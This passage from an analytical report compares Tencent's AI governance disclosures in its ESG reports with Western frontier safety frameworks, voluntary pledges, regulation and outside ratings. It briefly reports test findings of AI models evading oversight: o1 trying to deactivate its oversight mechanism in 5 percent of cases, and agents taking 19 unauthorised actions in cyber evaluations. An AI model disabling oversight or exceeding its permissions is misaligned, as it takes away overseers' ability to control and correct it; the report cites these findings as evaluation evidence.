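Microsoft and Google publish yearly reports on responsible AI, separate from their environmental reporting. These are the closest Western equivalents of Tencent's AI pages because they also describe how a whole company governs AI. Tencent's pages differ more from Western developers' frontier safety frameworks and system cards. A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. A system card is published with a particular model and describes its safety tests and their results.

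Tencent does not appear to have published a frontier safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that had one by December 2025. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. The AI section of Tencent's 2025 ESG report, published four months later, does not mention such a framework.

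In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have written a framework of this kind. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses it to assess models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and strategic deception.

Three people from Tencent also contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the paper recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance. It does not represent the views of contributors' employers, so it does not commit Tencent to these practices. But their involvement makes it unlikely that Tencent has left out thresholds because no one there knows about them.

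### Six questions

The table compares four documents on six questions: Tencent's 2024 and 2025 ESG reports, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Question | Tencent | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers does it name? | Privacy and data leaks, bias, misuse, harmful or false output, deepfakes, attacks on AI systems | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research in sensitive fields | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
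| What capability level triggers action? | None given; "safety red lines" without a definition | Four thresholds, two of them for weapons | Three tiers for each danger except manipulation |
| Does it publish test results for each model? | Not in the ESG reports | Yes, in Risk Reports every three to six months and in system cards, with some redactions | Yes, in system cards or other reports at launch |
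| Who can stop a release? | Several departments review models jointly; nobody named as having the final say | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a separate trust must also approve | A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership can override |
| Do outsiders test? | Outside bodies have certified Hunyuan and Tencent Cloud; no scores | Outside tests "as appropriate"; outside review of a Risk Report compulsory only in certain cases | It may use independent evaluators |
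| Does it disclose incidents? | No cybersecurity or data-breach incidents in 2024; no count of AI incidents | It may tell the public about serious breaches of its policy | It reports to the authorities where the law requires |

The first two rows show the most important differences. Tencent names dangers that an ordinary user might meet, such as a leak of personal data or a convincing fake video. Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate in these documents on rare events that could kill many people. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic covers everyday harms in other documents, such as its usage policy, but Tencent has no equivalent document for catastrophic harms.

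If tests showed that a new model could guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon, the model would cross Anthropic's first threshold. At that threshold, Anthropic promises to use software to screen for dangerous requests, check who gets exemptions, search for ways around these defences, and apply security controls. OpenAI would place the same model in the second of its three tiers, and says it would not release the model unless safeguards reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. At Tencent, several departments would presumably discuss the result before launch, but the company has not stated in its publications whether it would delay the release. This matters most for Hunyuan's open versions, because Tencent cannot control their use after release.

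The Western thresholds are less exact than they look. Anthropic gives figures for its threshold on automated AI research, which a model would cross if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. But its weapons thresholds depend on words such as "significantly". OpenAI bases its decision on preset test scores and "a holistic judgment", so people could disagree about any borderline model.

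Google DeepMind and Meta also have frameworks, which the Future of Life Institute assesses in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It notes that Google DeepMind's current framework covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and models in internal use, and that Meta has added detail on how it identifies risks. It asks both companies to make their thresholds measurable and to arrange independent audits. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement.

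### What published results add

Two models from late 2024 show what readers can learn from published tests. In November 2024, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that Hunyuan was world class by some measures and possibly the best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, quotes this judgement in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), which also gives safety findings for OpenAI's o1, from the same period. In tests, o1 tried to deactivate its oversight mechanism in 5 percent of cases, and its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk was "medium".

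For the same year, Tencent reported that over 1,000 employees took part in its security assessments. That figure measures effort, whereas the 5 percent figure for o1 is a test result, and an unflattering one. The result depends heavily on how the testers set up the situation, so it doesn't show how likely o1 is to misbehave for an ordinary user. But other researchers can question the set-up, and readers can ask whether the next model does better. Such figures would be out of place in an ESG report, but Tencent could publish them with each model.

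The contrast was sharper by 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI could announce this only because it had already defined the "critical" level. It also says that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot show otherwise.

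Tencent promoted Hunyuan 2.0 that January in a press release, AAP's *Tencent Cloud at Davos*. The company highlighted the model's 406 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time, and the use of Hunyuan in more than 900 of its own business scenarios.

Tencent also publishes safety work outside its ESG reports. In March 2026, Tencent Cloud and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology released guidelines on securing AI agents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites. Such guidelines can help other companies protect their systems, but they do not replace results for Tencent's own models.

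### Two sets of promises

Many Western developers wrote their safety frameworks because they had promised to. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Tencent did not sign. The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu, now called Z.ai, although Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand.

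Seven months later, Tencent signed the AI Safety Commitment, the Chinese pledge whose six parts the previous section compared with Tencent's 2024 report. Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones, because the two texts are very similar and sometimes use identical wording. Both include attack tests and openness about a model's limitations.

The Seoul commitments and those of the China AI Industry Alliance differ most on when a company should stop developing or deploying a model. Seoul signatories must define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose it and give examples. If they cannot keep the risk below that point, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The Alliance asks only for "realistic safety risk baselines" and does not say what should happen when a model exceeds one. The Seoul text also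 calls for both internal and external attack testing, whereas the Chinese text does not specify that outsiders should be involved.

The Chinese pledge is more demanding in other areas, with fuller requirements on training data and infrastructure and a specific line on precautions for open-source models. That line matters for Tencent, which releases many such models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. He also thinks the Chinese pledge may carry more weight than a voluntary text normally would, because the academy behind it belongs to the industry ministry and earlier recommendations from the same alliance contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

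Signing the Seoul text might not have changed what Tencent publishes. More Chinese companies signed in February 2025, including MiniMax, which is backed by Alibaba and Tencent, according to the news service MLex (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists MiniMax and two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and 01.AI, among the signatories that had not yet published a framework. All three also signed the Chinese pledge. A French company, Mistral, is on the list too. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

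### What the law requires

Chinese developers have a good reply to some of this: a regulator checks their models before launch. A company must file any model it wants to launch legally in China with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and must meet its standards, as the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains. OpenAI, by contrast, decides for itself under its framework whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and documents its reasons. (The US government can intervene in other ways. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds, days after its release.)

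China has binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that domestic rules and national standards give Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. Tencent may therefore report AI incidents to the authorities even though its ESG reports do not mention any.

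But the filing is no substitute for a system card. The China Media Project considers the Chinese regulator's standards "worlds away" from what Western developers mean by AI safety. To illustrate this, it asked three approved chatbots to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture, a politically sensitive subject in China. A model could meet a regulator's standards on political content and still be good at finding weaknesses in a hospital's computer network. Tencent's ESG reports also do not include any results from the filing.

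Some Western disclosure is now compulsory too. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Under these rules, it publishes a framework, writes a report on its risk assessment for each covered model, and notifies the authorities of certain serious incidents. At least every six months, it reviews whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the voluntary frameworks helped lay the foundation for these laws and for New York's RAISE Act.

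The law may already have led OpenAI to cover more risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of dangerous capability. In April 2025, the company said it would address manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models (Fortune, 2025). A year later, harmful manipulation was one of the four risks in the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators, though the company was still working out how to assess that risk.

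Much of the rest remains voluntary. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework and addresses California's requirements in separate documents. Its outside reviews of Risk Reports are also voluntary.

### What the Western documents do not prove

Companies can change the rules they set for themselves. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy was its fifth that year. In the original version, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a list of measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises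 to delay its most capable models when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

OpenAI also loosened its rules. Until April 2025, it had said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. It then said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Outsiders could see these changes because the earlier promises were public. Tencent may also have relaxed an internal rule, but outsiders could not tell.

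Even an unchanged framework can be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and found commitments so vague that readers often could not predict what a company would do or judge whether it had kept its word. A developer that adopted the best practices found in the group would score 54 percent, three times the median.

Models from companies with detailed frameworks still misbehave in tests. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber evaluations, with no known harm. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), a commentary by a Tsinghua University scholar, cites the finding as a sign of how hard it is to control more capable systems. The finding reflects badly on the models, but it is the kind of outside evidence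 that Tencent's ESG reports lack.

### Outside grades and ESG ratings

The summer 2026 AI Safety Index grades nine developers, but not Tencent. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each area. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failed.

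The Chinese developers' grades are a poor guide to what Tencent would have received, partly because Z.ai answered the survey and the institute considers it more transparent than its Chinese peers. The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tested carefully but published little would score poorly. Regulation can also raise a grade. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks although neither had published one, and the institute says these grades largely reflect China's regulatory environment.

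The ratings firm MSCI raised Tencent's ESG rating from BB to BBB in 2024 and then to A in October 2025, an upgrade that Tencent lists among its achievements for the year. MSCI grades companies from CCC to AAA on how well they manage environmental, social and governance risks that could affect their finances, compared with others in the same industry. Tencent could therefore earn a better rating by strengthening its board or its privacy controls without changing Hunyuan. An investor could not tell from the rating whether Hunyuan would help a criminal plan a cyberattack. Someone would have to test the model, and a tester with enough computing power could test the open versions without asking Tencent.
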